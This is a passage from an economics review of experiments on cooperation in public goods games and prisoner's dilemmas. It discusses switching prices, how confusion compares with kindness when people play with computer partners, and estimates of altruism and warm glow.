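Palfrey and Prisbrey reused their design of changing token values with 48 first-year economics students in Barcelona, and came close to measuring a switching price across aligned choices and dilemmas. Each student had nine tokens per round, each worth between 1 and 20 points if kept. Every token contributed earned each of the four group members 6 points in some rounds and 10 in others. When the return was 6, a student whose tokens were worth 4 points did best by contributing them. A student whose tokens were worth 9 faced a dilemma, because she lost 3 points for each token she contributed, while the other three members gained 18 in total.

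They estimated each student's switching point in each of four ten-round blocks, which gave 192 estimates. The median estimate was at the selfish point, where keeping a token becomes more profitable than contributing it. About 30 per cent of the estimates were exactly there, and two-thirds were within 3 points of it. The remaining third were split evenly between cases where students kept contributing at higher costs and cases where they stopped while contributing was still profitable.

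Palfrey and Prisbrey then discarded every decision in which contributing was the selfish choice, which removed the cases where people didn't contribute even though it was in their own interest. In the remaining data, contributions were about as large as other researchers had reported, even though the median switching point was the one a selfish person would choose.

The symmetry does not prove that nobody was generous, because a group in which some people like helping and equally many dislike it would also average out at the selfish point. Each estimate also rests on ten rounds, and when several switching points fitted equally well, Palfrey and Prisbrey chose the one nearest to the selfish point. They report that ties occurred in only a few cases. In their earlier study in California, they used the same rule for ties and classified 56 per cent of such observations as selfish.

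Their benchmark is a calculation of where a selfish player should switch, whereas the solo version would measure where each player does switch when nobody else can gain. A calculated benchmark cannot correct for a player's habits or misunderstandings. A student who contributes 3 points beyond the selfish point because she has misread the payoff table has the same switching point as a student who would give up 3 points to help.

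### A social dilemma and a common-interest game

Researchers have also compared a dilemma with an aligned version played by the same people. In *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems* (Gavassa Pérez, 2022), 318 students at the University of Nottingham played two public goods games online in pairs. In both games, each player had 30 tokens and could contribute 0, 10, 20 or 30 of them. Each player's return per token contributed, m, was 0.6 in the social dilemma and 1.2 in the aligned version, which Gavassa Pérez calls a common-interest game.

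Contributing ten tokens to the social dilemma cost a player 4 tokens after the return and earned the partner 6. In the common-interest game, the same contribution earned the player 2 and the partner 12. The comparison therefore changes the player's own incentive and also doubles the partner's gain. If people contribute more in the common-interest game, it could be because they profit from contributing or because it helps the partner more. A closer match would have kept m at 0.6 and given the contributor a private bonus of 6 tokens for every ten contributed.

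Students had to answer questions about the incentives correctly before they could play. They then stated what they would contribute for each possible contribution by the partner. As in the known-choice version, they didn't have to guess what the partner would do. One randomly selected game determined each student's pay. Gavassa Pérez varied which game came first and gave no feedback until the end.

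He sorted the students by how their contributions responded to their partner's. Besides conditional cooperators, he found free riders, who never contribute, and unconditional cooperators, who always contribute.

| Type | Social dilemma | Common-interest game |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Conditional cooperators | 80.2% | 57.5% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Others | 6.3% | 7.9% |

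About 44 per cent of the students changed type between the games, so default play cannot explain what they did. Purely selfish players should contribute nothing in the dilemma and everything in the common-interest game, but only 6 per cent of the students moved from free riding to unconditional cooperation. Another 25 per cent moved from conditional to unconditional cooperation, and they made up three-quarters of the unconditional cooperators in the common-interest game. An experimenter who saw only that game might have attributed their contributions to self-interest.

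Half of the students were conditional cooperators in both games, which is harder to explain. In the common-interest game, someone whose partner contributes nothing earns 30 tokens by also contributing nothing. Contributing everything would raise their own earnings to 36 and the partner's from 30 to 66. A player who matches the partner gives up 6 tokens to avoid ending 30 behind. Such a player still cares about the partner's earnings when there is no dilemma, but that concern now reduces cooperation. This is another reason not to treat cooperation in an aligned game as a baseline free of social motives.

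Inequality aversion can explain conditional cooperation in either game, but it does not easily explain the 25 per cent who changed. In the standard model, a player matches her partner's contribution in the dilemma if each token she is ahead bothers her more than losing 0.4 of a token. She contributes everything in the common-interest game if each token she is behind bothers her less than losing 0.2 of a token. The model assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so nobody should do both. In Gavassa Pérez's separate tests, however, 29 per cent of students violated this assumption. Some of them could do both, but probably too few to account for everyone who changed, because at least three-quarters of those he could measure minded being behind too much to contribute everything in the common-interest game.

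He proposes that many people follow a rule he calls blame avoidance, choosing the most profitable option that they don't consider blameworthy. To test this, he had the students rate the morality of each possible contribution by a stranger, from −50 to +50. In the dilemma, contributing nothing scored −3 on average when the partner also contributed nothing, but −34 when the partner contributed 30. On these average ratings, the smallest blameless contributions were 10, 10, 20 and 30 as the partner's contribution rose from 0 to 30. In the common-interest game the ratings were very similar, but contributing everything was both blameless and the most profitable choice, so someone following the rule would contribute everything whatever the partner did. Someone can therefore behave differently in the two games without changing her view of what is right. His analysis favoured blame avoidance, inequality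 aversion and a concern for whoever earns less as explanations of behaviour in both games.

The experiment used only two values of m, so it cannot measure a switching price. If a student contributed at 1.2 but not at 0.6, the experimenter would know only that she switched somewhere in between, and her net cost at that point could even be negative. To find the price, he would have to offer her a series of returns while keeping the partner's gain fixed.

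### How a false difference can arise

A difference between two switching prices reflects everything that changed between the versions, including things the experimenter did not mean to change. Beliefs about the partner are the most likely unintended change. If the experimenter makes the game aligned for both players, Ann will expect Ben to pay, since it is now in his interest. If she is a conditional cooperator who had thought him equally likely to pay or keep, she would now be willing to give up £5 beyond any bonus, instead of £2.50, even though her preferences have not changed. The experimenter can avoid this by changing only Ann's payoffs, or by using a separate list for each choice Ben might make.

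Confusion can also depend on the partner. The confused player in the table made the same mistake about Ben and the computer, so it cancelled out. Another player might believe that generosity makes Ben more likely to pay, but know that it cannot affect a computer's draw. He switches at £2 in the dilemma and £0 in the solo version, so V is £2 even though he wants only money. Experiments with computer partners have the same problem. A direct question, such as whether paying changes the chance that Ben pays, would identify some of these players.

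Dal Bó and Fréchette report in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who chose the risky but efficient option in a stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games with no fixed end. This link could have a similar effect. One possible reason for it is that some people are readier than others to rely on a stranger. That readiness can be profitable in a repeated game, since cooperating now may bring cooperation later. If players bring the same habit to a single round, it will raise their price in the dilemma but not in a solo version, where there is nobody to rely on, and V will include the increase.

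Wording can change choices even when the money is the same. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes an experiment by Gneezy in which one player could earn more by sending another player a false message. People behaved differently when they chose between the same sums without having to lie. This matched version worked well for Gneezy because he wanted to study lying, but the same sensitivity is a problem when measuring the value of cooperating. If Ann's first list offers to "help Ben" and her second to "give up £3", part of V may come from the word "help". Both lists should use the same neutral labels, though the instructions must still make clear that nobody gains in the solo version.

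Instructions may matter even in an aligned game, where the best choice looks obvious. Palfrey and Prisbrey's players almost always contributed when it was in their own interest, whereas Saijo and Yamaguchi found a contribution rate of only 58 per cent in a comparable game. Saijo and Yamaguchi's results differed significantly between their two sets of instructions. They also used larger groups than Palfrey and Prisbrey, ran the game by hand and gave players 20 seconds to decide. Palfrey and Prisbrey had no satisfactory explanation for the gap. An experimenter cannot subtract another study's baseline from his own results when baselines differ this much.

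The order of the lists matters because people learn. In the Barcelona experiment, Palfrey and Prisbrey found that experience lowered the error rate by about 3 percentage points. Under the logit rule from the first section, a player who wants only money pays a £2 cost 27 per cent of the time if μ is £2, and 12 per cent of the time if practice has brought μ down to £1. If everyone fills in the dilemma list first, this 15-point drop will look like a value placed on cooperating, and if everyone fills it in second, the same drop will hide part of any real value. A player may also copy her first answers onto the second list to be consistent, which pushes V towards zero.

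The usual remedy for order effects is to have half the players start with one list and half with the other. Gavassa Pérez did this with his two games and reports that the order had no significant effect on choices. Comparing only the lists that players filled in first removes order effects, but each player then supplies just one price, so the experimenter can calculate V for the group but not for any individual.

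Facing a series of prices may itself affect how people behave. When token values changed privately from round to round, Palfrey and Prisbrey saw almost no contributions when a token was worth 3.33 times its return to the contributor. They then ran a session in which everyone faced that ratio in every round and knew it. Contributions began high and declined, as they had in earlier experiments by Isaac and Walker. Revealing the varying token values to the whole group did not raise contributions, so secrecy apparently did not explain the difference, and Palfrey and Prisbrey had no complete explanation. Both lists therefore need the same prices in the same arrangement, and a V measured this way may not predict how much the same people would sacrifice in a game with one fixed price.

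## How much cooperation remains when nobody else can benefit?

Economists have run cruder versions of the solo comparison since the 1990s. They keep the price of cooperating the same, remove the people who would benefit, and measure how much cooperation remains. In most of these experiments about half remains, but in one nobody cooperated. Economists still disagree about whether the people who keep cooperating have misunderstood the game.

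### Pay by rank

Andreoni took away the group's gain by changing how he paid people. Groups of five played the public goods game described earlier, with new groups in each of ten rounds. In one version, he ranked the five by their earnings in the game and paid the highest 95 cents, then 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents. The prizes add up to $4 whatever anyone does, so contributing cannot make the group richer. It only moves the contributor down the ranking and others up, so keeping everything is still the best way to make money.

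Seeing their rank might itself change how people behave, perhaps by making them want to win. Andreoni therefore ran another version that showed people their rank but paid them in the ordinary way. Each version had 40 players.

| Version | Players who contributed something | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 72% | 44% |
| Ordinary pay, ranks shown | 57% | 23% |
| Pay by rank | 26% | 13% |

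Andreoni counted everyone who contributed under rank pay as confused. Averaged over the ten rounds, their number was 33 per cent of the number who contributed in the ordinary game. He attributed another 43 per cent to kindness, because that many more people contributed when they were shown their ranks but not paid by them. Showing ranks without changing pay reduced the number of contributors by the remaining 24 per cent, either by clearing up confusion or by dampening kindness. Kindness therefore accounts for 43–67 per cent of contributors in the ordinary game, and confusion for 33–57 per cent.

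These shares count anyone who contributed at least one token. If we count tokens instead, confusion accounts for 28 per cent of contributions and kindness for 23 per cent, and nearly half could be due to either. Andreoni's summary that cooperation is about half kindness and half confusion describes how many people contribute, and we can learn little from it about how much they give.

Players paid by rank can also still help others, by giving up their own prize so that somebody else gets a better one. One student switched to contributing everything halfway through to "give others a chance", which counts as confusion under Andreoni's method. Rank pay is also harder to understand than ordinary pay, so it may have confused people who would have understood the ordinary game. Both problems make confusion look more common than it is.

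### Computer partners

In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, 20 students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in groups of four people, and another 32 each played with three computers, so nobody else could benefit from what those 32 contributed. Everyone had 50 tokens a round, and each member's return per token contributed (m) was again 0.5. The experimenters set the computers' contributions in advance, at the average level of the human groups in the same round. Before every round, they reminded the students playing with computers that their choices could not change those contributions.

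Students contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens when their partners were human and 28.6 per cent when their partners were computers. Since 28.6 is 54 per cent of 52.8, Houser and Kurzban attributed 54 per cent of contributions with human partners to confusion. The true share could be higher, because the incentives may be easier to see when the partners are computers, or lower, because some students may have contributed to save the experimenters money or to avoid looking greedy.

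Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, also studied confused players, but matched the human and computer groups more closely. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005) give the figures. They also point out a flaw in Houser and Kurzban's design: students with computer partners learned what their partners would contribute before making their own choice, whereas students with human partners learned this only afterwards.

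Ferraro and Vossler matched each of 80 players in human groups with a twin who played with computers. The computers copied the choices of the first player's groupmates, so the twin saw the same contributions in the same rounds. A sealed envelope on the twin's desk contained those choices, so that the twin could check at the end that the computers had not reacted to anything. Players contributed 32.5 per cent of their tokens with people and 16.8 per cent with computers, so 52 per cent of the contributions remained when nobody else could benefit.

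Cotten and colleagues describe two further experiments of this kind. Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe had 85 Cornell students play a single round in groups of 21. Each student had $12, and every dollar contributed paid 7 cents to each member, up to a limit. Students gave $2.14 on average with human partners and $1.16 with computers, so 54 per cent of the giving remained with computers. Women gave 92 cents more than men with human partners and $1.24 more with computers, so the gap with human partners does not show that women were more generous.

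In Cotten and colleagues' own experiment, 23 students played with human partners and 30 with computers. Each student made ten decisions, and the contributor's return, the partners' return and the group size varied between decisions. Contributions were 35 per cent with people and 27 per cent with computers, so about 75 per cent of the contributions remained when nobody else could benefit.

Another method keeps the beneficiaries in the game without mentioning them to the player. *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that people cooperated at similar levels whether or not they were told that their contributions helped others.

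### Conditional cooperators who match computers

Averages cannot show which players cooperate with computers. Economists usually sort players into types with the strategy method, which Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr applied to public goods games in 2001. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2017) describe the method in *The strategic sophistication of conditional cooperators*. Each of four players has 20 tokens and first chooses a contribution without knowing what the others will do. She then fills in a table with 21 rows, stating what she would contribute if the other three gave 0 tokens on average, then 1, and so on up to 20. At the end, the experimenters use one player's table and the first choices of the other three. Any row could count, so each player has a reason to answer all of them seriously.

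Free riders write zero in every row, whereas conditional cooperators give more when the others do. Many economists read this second pattern as evidence of fairness, meaning that the player wants to do her share but doesn't want others to take advantage of her. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used such tables to study why contributions decline over repeated rounds. According to Cotten and colleagues, Fischbacher and Gächter claimed in an earlier version of the paper that confusion accounted for at most 17.5 per cent of contributions.

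In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play with computers and found the same types of player as in games with humans. Some people matched what the computers gave, although a computer cannot be treated unfairly or take advantage of anyone. How people played with computers correlated with how they played with humans, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more. In a University of Oxford press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said that researchers place too much confidence in these games as measures of social preferences.

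A confused player may copy her partners because she takes their contributions as a hint about what pays. Ferraro and Vossler call such players herders. A herder's table looks the same as a conditional cooperator's, so Cotten and colleagues regard 17.5 per cent as a lower bound on confusion. A player who doesn't know what to write next to the "7" printed in the table may also simply write 7, an effect that *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* calls anchoring.

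A later experiment came closer to the comparison Ann would make, because each of 845 participants filled in the table once for human partners and once for computers. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, which is the pattern a fair-minded player who understood the game should show.

### Why the estimates differ

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) got a very different result when they turned a prisoner's dilemma into a task with the same payoffs but no other player. Every participant took the dominant option. In the corresponding prisoner's dilemma, reported in their earlier paper, 28 per cent cooperated.

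| Experiment | Cooperation with people | Cooperation with no human beneficiary | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | 52.8% of tokens | 28.6% | 54% |
| Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe | $2.14 of $12 | $1.16 | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler | 32.5% of tokens | 16.8% | 52% |
| Cotten and colleagues | 35% of tokens | 27% | about 75% |
| Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre | 28% of players | 0% | 0% |

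The complexity of the game probably explains part of the gap. A prisoner's dilemma has two options, and when no other player can benefit, the player only has to see which one pays more. In a public goods game, players choose among dozens of contributions and have to work out that a token that earns the group two cents earns them only half a cent. The largest share of cooperation remained in Cotten and colleagues' experiment, where the returns changed from one decision to the next.

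Observing no errors doesn't prove that nobody makes mistakes in simple games. No errors among 30 people would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 per cent, and no errors among 100 with a rate of about 3 per cent. A task with no other player also can't reveal mistakes about how another player would respond.

Instructions matter too. Experimenters usually describe public goods games in neutral language, and only a quarter of the people in Ferraro and Vossler's focus group could work out from the instructions that giving nothing earns a player the most. Many thought they were playing something like a stag hunt, in which contributing pays if everyone else does too. By contrast, when Cotten and colleagues asked the students with human partners what would earn the group the most, all of them answered correctly.

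One of the three then tried plainer instructions on 25 students in an environmental economics course, telling them that the experiment was about voluntary contributions to a public good and that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. Only three students failed to identify the selfish choice. Yet contributions started at about 50 per cent and were still around 40 per cent in round ten, which is hard to explain if misunderstanding normally accounts for half of contributions. But the trial had no computer groups for comparison, and the new wording may have made students more willing to give.

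Practice should reduce confusion, but the experimental evidence is mixed. When Andreoni paid players by rank, the share who contributed anything fell from 65 per cent in round one to 7.5 per cent in round ten. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, contributions fell from 46 to 14 per cent when people played with computers, but only from 62 to 51 per cent when they played with other people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that fading confusion could explain the whole decline in the ordinary game. However, Ferraro and Vossler's players still contributed 10 per cent of their tokens in round 25 when playing with computers. Their contributions had fallen largely because they followed the computers, which repeated the decline in the human groups.

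Players in an ordinary repeated game see both what their groupmates gave and what they earned themselves. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment with 616 participants that separated the two kinds of information and found that learning about earnings drove the decline in contributions. This is more consistent with players learning how to make money than with altruists becoming disappointed in their groupmates.

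In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) concluded instead that simple learning could not produce the pattern that economists attribute to conditional cooperators. They kept some players confused by withholding information needed to understand the game. In their 2008 comment on Houser and Kurzban, they had reported that learning by confused players explained 41 per cent of the change in contributions over time.

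### Is it really confusion?

A blog post, *Conditional cooperation* (2016), objects that Burton-Chellew and colleagues' argument is circular because it assumes that people cannot understand the instructions for a public goods game but can understand that their partners are computers. Players who missed that detail may have been trying to be fair to partners they thought were human. The objection is reasonable for an experiment in which behaviour hardly changed, but it is less convincing against Houser and Kurzban or Ferraro and Vossler, whose players gave computers about half as much as they gave people, so many of them must have noticed the difference. The post also argues that students at top universities can surely follow simple instructions, but the Cornell students gave $1.16 to computers, which suggests otherwise.

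In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce participants' confusion through training. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could play. Afterwards, only 2.5 per cent in one study and 4 per cent in another failed to say which contribution would earn them the most when the others had given 30. But 74 per cent of those in the second study answered wrongly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute, a question taken from Burton-Chellew and colleagues.

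Strømland and colleagues argue that the second question also picks up a mistake, because players may believe that their contribution influences what others give in the same round. The subtraction counts players as kind if they believe this only of human partners, as it did with the player who thought he could influence Ben but not a computer's draw.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no group with the usual, shorter training, so they could not show that the quiz had reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues' participants also kept cooperating with computers. In an earlier experiment by Fosgaard and others with 2,042 people, about 40 per cent failed a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues used, although they had also passed a quiz.

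A more direct test is to tell people which choice earns them the most. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment in which 93 students in Munich played in groups of three with 20 tokens each. About half of them read an extra paragraph explaining that they would earn the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did. Over ten rounds, these informed students contributed 7.5 tokens on average, and the rest contributed 9.1. Conditional cooperators made up 67 per cent of the informed students and 60 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

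With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.4 tokens or more, which is over a third of the usual contribution. If misunderstanding produced half of all contributions and the paragraph corrected it, contributions would have fallen by about 4.6 tokens, which is large enough to detect. So either misunderstanding produces less than half of contributions, or the paragraph did not correct it. The students given the paragraph did no better on the control questions, so they may not have understood it. Much of what people give to computers may also be default play, which explaining the payoffs would not necessarily change.

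Fallucchi and colleagues tested whether conditional cooperators simply copy others. Each of their 148 participants in Norwich had 20 tokens, and the screen showed what each token was worth to the participant and to the group. In the ordinary game, some people matched the others' contributions one for one. In another game, each additional token a player kept was worth less, so a selfish player did best by contributing seven tokens whatever the others gave. A copier would still contribute three tokens when the others averaged three. Most of the one-for-one matchers instead contributed seven when the others gave little, and matched them only when they gave more than seven, so they evidently knew what they were giving up. The clear labels may have helped them, so we can't conclude that players understand the standard instructions equally well.

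### When cooperating with a machine pays

Cooperating with a computer is a mistake for a selfish player only if the computer cannot react. In a repeated game, a selfish player may cooperate now so that the computer will cooperate later. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot that followed the grim trigger rule. It cooperated until the player defected once, then defected for the rest of the game. Players knew this rule and the probability δ that the game would continue after each round.

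A player earned 75 points in a round of mutual cooperation, 30 in a round of mutual defection, and 120 if she defected while the robot cooperated. If she defects from the start, she gains 45 points in the first round (120 − 75) and loses 45 in each later round (75 − 30). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals one when δ is 0.5. A player who wants only points should therefore always cooperate if δ is above 0.5 and always defect if it is below.

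People broadly followed these incentives. When δ was 0.1, cooperating throughout lowered their score by 40 points on average, and they cooperated in 9.5 per cent of first rounds. When δ was 0.7, it raised their score by 60 points, and they cooperated in 76 per cent. Across all the games, players cooperated in 48 per cent of first rounds, although doing so was to their advantage in only 33 per cent. About half also cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which was pointless because the robot keeps defecting once a player has defected.

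Duffy and colleagues offer a model that shows how default play could produce such mistakes. A player brings a default estimate, d, of how much better it is to cooperate than to defect, based on life outside the laboratory. Thinking about the game gives her a second estimate, s, which may contain errors. She combines them as

estimate = λs + (1 − λ)d

where λ is closer to 1 the more reliable her thinking is, and she cooperates if the result is positive. Suppose δ is 0.1, she correctly works out that s is −40, and her default is +40. If λ is 0.75, her combined estimate is −20 and she defects. If λ is 0.25, it is +20, so she cooperates and loses money although nobody benefits. In the experiment, people with higher scores on a reasoning test responded more strongly to δ. Those with lower scores cooperated more if they described themselves as patient, although their patience had no bearing on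 what paid.

Repetition also complicates the earlier comparisons. Houser and Kurzban's computers ignored what players did, but their human groups stayed together for ten rounds, so a selfish player could contribute early to keep the others contributing. The extra cooperation with people may therefore reflect strategy as well as concern for them. *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) reports that some people cooperate more when they know their groupmates will be told about it.

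Forming new groups every round, as Andreoni did, removes most of this incentive. But strategy may explain only part of the drop in cooperation between fixed and changing groups. Reuben and Suetens point out in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* that conditional cooperators may also give less in changing groups because they expect less from others. The Cornell experiment avoids this problem by having only one round, and people grouped with computers still contributed 54 per cent as much as those grouped with other people.

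### Rates are not prices

All the comparisons with computer partners subtract one cooperation rate from another. Suppose 50 people out of 100 cooperate with a person and 25 out of 100 would cooperate with a computer. If everyone who cooperates with the computer also cooperates with the person, 25 people cooperate only when somebody benefits. The other 25 cooperators may be confused or playing a default, but some of them may also care about the person. So between 25 and 50 of the cooperators could value cooperating, and we can't narrow that range from the two rates alone. Conditional cooperators who keep their money because they expect others to keep theirs would add to the number of people who value cooperating.

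The rates do show how much money people gave up at the one price each experiment offered. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, players contributed about 12 more tokens a round to people than to computers. Each token cost them a net half a cent, so the extra cooperation cost about 6 cents a round and earned their three partners a total of 18 cents. In the Cornell experiment, the extra 98 cents cost the contributor about 91 cents after her own return. Neither figure is a switching price, because a player who contributes all 50 tokens gives up 25 cents, and the experimenter doesn't know whether she would have stopped at 30 cents or at $30.

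Cotten and colleagues also used the error model of Goeree and colleagues to estimate, from the ten decisions, how much students would give up to raise a partner's earnings by a dollar. Depending on the version of the model, students appeared willing to give up 5 or 15 cents when their partners were human, and 4 or 16 cents when their partners were computers, although the computers received no money.

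Both groups contributed more, by similar amounts, when the partners' return or the group size increased. When the return to every member, including the contributor, doubled in groups of four, contributions rose by 4.7 tokens with people and 5.0 with computers. On average, the students gave people about two tokens more than they gave computers, but this difference stayed roughly the same however much the partners stood to gain.

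## Does the price people accept rise with what the other person gains?

The solo version compares only two gains for Ben, £6 and nothing. An experimenter can learn more by trying other amounts, such as £3. If Ann gives up money because she wants Ben to have more, she should accept a higher price to bring him £6 than to bring him £3. If she would pay the same for either, she values something about cooperating other than Ben's gain.

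The relationship can be written as

P(b) = w + a·b

where P(b) is a player's switching price when the other player gains b, and a is the weight she puts on each pound of that gain. The letter w now stands only for the part of the price that stays the same whatever b is. Economists usually attribute this fixed part to warm glow, and the part that grows with b to altruism.

For Carol, another player in Ann's position, w is £1 and a is 1/3. She will give up £1 when nobody gains, £2 when her partner gains £3, and £3 when he gains £6. The experimenter sees only these three prices, but can calculate a and w from them. Carol's price rises by £1 for every extra £3 her partner gains, so a is 1/3. Subtracting a·b from any of her prices leaves £1, which is w.

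For this to work, the three lists must show Carol the same costs and differ only in her partner's gain. In each list, he must have the same choice of paying £2 to give her £6. If the experimenter raised both gains together, Carol could also hope to receive more from him.

A single player's a is hard to measure. With £1 steps, each of Carol's true prices could be up to £1 higher than her answers show, so the lists for gains of £0 and £6 only show that her a is between 1/6 and 1/2. If the steps were finer but each price had an independent error of 80p, an estimate based on gains of £3 and £6 would have a standard error of 0.38, which is larger than Carol's a. Using gains of £1 and £12 would reduce the standard error to 0.10.

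### Players whom one subtraction cannot separate

| Player | Price in the solo version | Price when partner gains £3 | Price when partner gains £6 | V when partner gains £6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | £1 | £2 | £3 | £2 |
| Warm-glow cooperator | £0 | £2 | £2 | £2 |
| Default player | £6 or more | £6 or more | £6 or more | Unknown, but looks like £0 |
| Player who reacts to social wording | £0 | £6 or more | £6 or more | £6 or more |

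Carol and the warm-glow cooperator have the same V, but only the price Carol accepts depends on how much her partner gains. The warm-glow cooperator responds to price, since he refuses to give up £3, but he would give up £2 to bring his partner £1, which leaves the pair £1 worse off.

He gets satisfaction only when there is a recipient, so he pays nothing in the solo version. The experimenter should estimate w from the lists in which somebody gains and compare it with the solo price. Both figures are £1 for Carol, but his are £2 and £0, and the difference measures how much he values having somebody to give to.

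The last player in the table pays in every row when the instructions mention another person, and keeps his money when they don't. He gets the highest value from the subtraction, although he ignores both the cost and the gain. The woman who would give up £50 rather than defect would give the same answers. To tell them apart, the experimenter can keep the partner in the instructions but cut the partner's gain to a penny. She stops paying, because giving up £1 to give someone a penny does not help the pair, while the player who reacts to wording keeps paying. A player with more than £6 worth of warm glow would also keep paying, and only a longer list could identify him.

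Confusion can also make the price a player accepts rise with his partner's gain. A player who thinks he will receive that gain himself will pay up to £3 for a gain of £3 and up to £6 for a gain of £6, so he appears to have an a of 1. The experimenter can check for this by varying b with a computer partner, whose gain nobody receives.

### Separating altruism, warm glow and error

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied cost and gain independently. In groups of two or four, 32 students in Virginia and South Carolina made ten decisions about how many of 25 tokens to contribute. A student earned 5 cents for each token kept. For each token contributed, the student got back 4 or 2 cents, a net cost of 1 or 3 cents, and each other group member received between 2 and 12 cents. A ten-sided die determined which decision counted. Students made all ten decisions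 before learning what anyone else had done, so they had no reason to give in the hope of encouraging others.

These are the average contributions in groups of two:

| Net cost per token | Partner's gain per token | Tokens contributed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 6.7 |
| 1 cent | 4 cents | 12.4 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 11.7 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents | 14.5 |
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 |

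With the cost fixed at 1 cent, contributions roughly doubled as the partner's gain rose sixfold. Most of the increase came as that gain went from 2 to 4 cents. Contributions did not change significantly from 4 to 6 cents, but rose significantly again from 6 to 12. Across the whole experiment, the contributor's own cost had the strongest effect.

To turn contributions into weights, Goeree and colleagues used the logit rule again. In their fullest model, a contributed token is worth w + aB − c to a player, where c is its net cost and B the total gain to the others. The probability of contributing x tokens is proportional to

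exp[x(w + aB − c)/μ]

Changes in c show how strongly people respond to money, which fixes μ. Changes in B with c held constant then give a, and the overall level of giving determines w. When w + aB equals c, every contribution from 0 to 25 tokens is equally likely in the model, so the average is 12.5. The switching price is in effect the cost at which average giving crosses half the tokens.

The estimate of a was 0.10, so a typical student would give up at most 10 cents to raise someone else's earnings by a dollar. When Goeree and colleagues added warm glow to the model, they estimated it at −0.10 cents per token, which was not significantly different from zero. A model with warm glow but no altruism fitted the data less well.

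On these estimates, error accounts for far more of the giving than altruism does. With a at 0.10, the switching price for a gain of 6 cents is 0.6 cents per token, which is less than either cost in the experiment. With μ at its estimated value of 19 cents, students who cared nothing for others would still contribute about 9.6 tokens on average at a cost of 1 cent. Adding altruism raises the prediction to 11.3, close to the 11.7 that students gave.

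That division depends on the assumption that error alone would spread contributions evenly from 0 to 25. Contributing always cost money in this experiment, so there were no aligned choices to test this assumption. If careless players tend to give small amounts, the model understates warm glow. The model can also count a habit as error, because a player who always gives half contributes about as much as the model predicts for someone choosing at random. *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022) cites an experiment by Capraro and colleagues in which some people appeared to follow simple rules like this one.

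A more serious problem is that people can respond to B without caring about anyone. Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler's students did so when their partners were computers. Goeree and colleagues didn't run their experiment with computer partners, so some or all of their 10 cents could come from students who misread the returns or who gave more because a number on the page was larger.

Estimated separately for each student, the weights also varied widely around the average, from −0.5 to 0.45. Six of the 29 estimates were negative, but only one was significantly below zero. Three other students contributed nothing in any decision, so their choices fitted a range of weights.

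The total gain also did not fully determine what people gave. At a cost of 3 cents per token, students contributed 7.7 tokens when one person received 6 cents per token, but 4.9 when three people received 2 cents each. The linear formula predicts 6.4 in both cases. Goeree and colleagues fit the data better with a formula in which each extra dollar to others matters less as those others earn more. An experimenter should therefore keep the number of recipients fixed while varying b, and use at least three values of b to test whether the relationship is linear.

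### Why Palfrey and Prisbrey found warm glow instead

Palfrey and Prisbrey had reached the opposite conclusion, with a little warm glow and no effect of altruism. In their experiment with changing token values, let r be what a token was worth to its owner and V what each of the four group members received if she contributed it. Contributing therefore cost r − V and gave the other three 3V between them, so an error-free player would contribute whenever

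r < V + w + 3aV

A player loses 3 points by contributing either a token worth 9 points when V is 6 or a token worth 13 when V is 10, but the others gain 18 points in the first case and 30 in the second. An altruist is more willing to contribute in the second case, while a player moved only by warm glow is equally willing in both.

Anderson and colleagues argue that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. According to them, Palfrey and Prisbrey's estimates imply a warm glow worth about 2.2 points per token on average, and about 1.6 for experienced players. Anderson and colleagues had themselves estimated a at 0.067 from other experiments, with no warm glow. In a group of four, this means contributing any token worth up to 1.2 times V. The two rules give nearly the same cutoffs:

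| V | Others' total gain | Highest token value contributed under warm glow (V + 2.2) | Highest token value contributed under altruism (1.2V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 18 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 12.2 | 12 |
| 15 | 45 | 17.2 | 18 |

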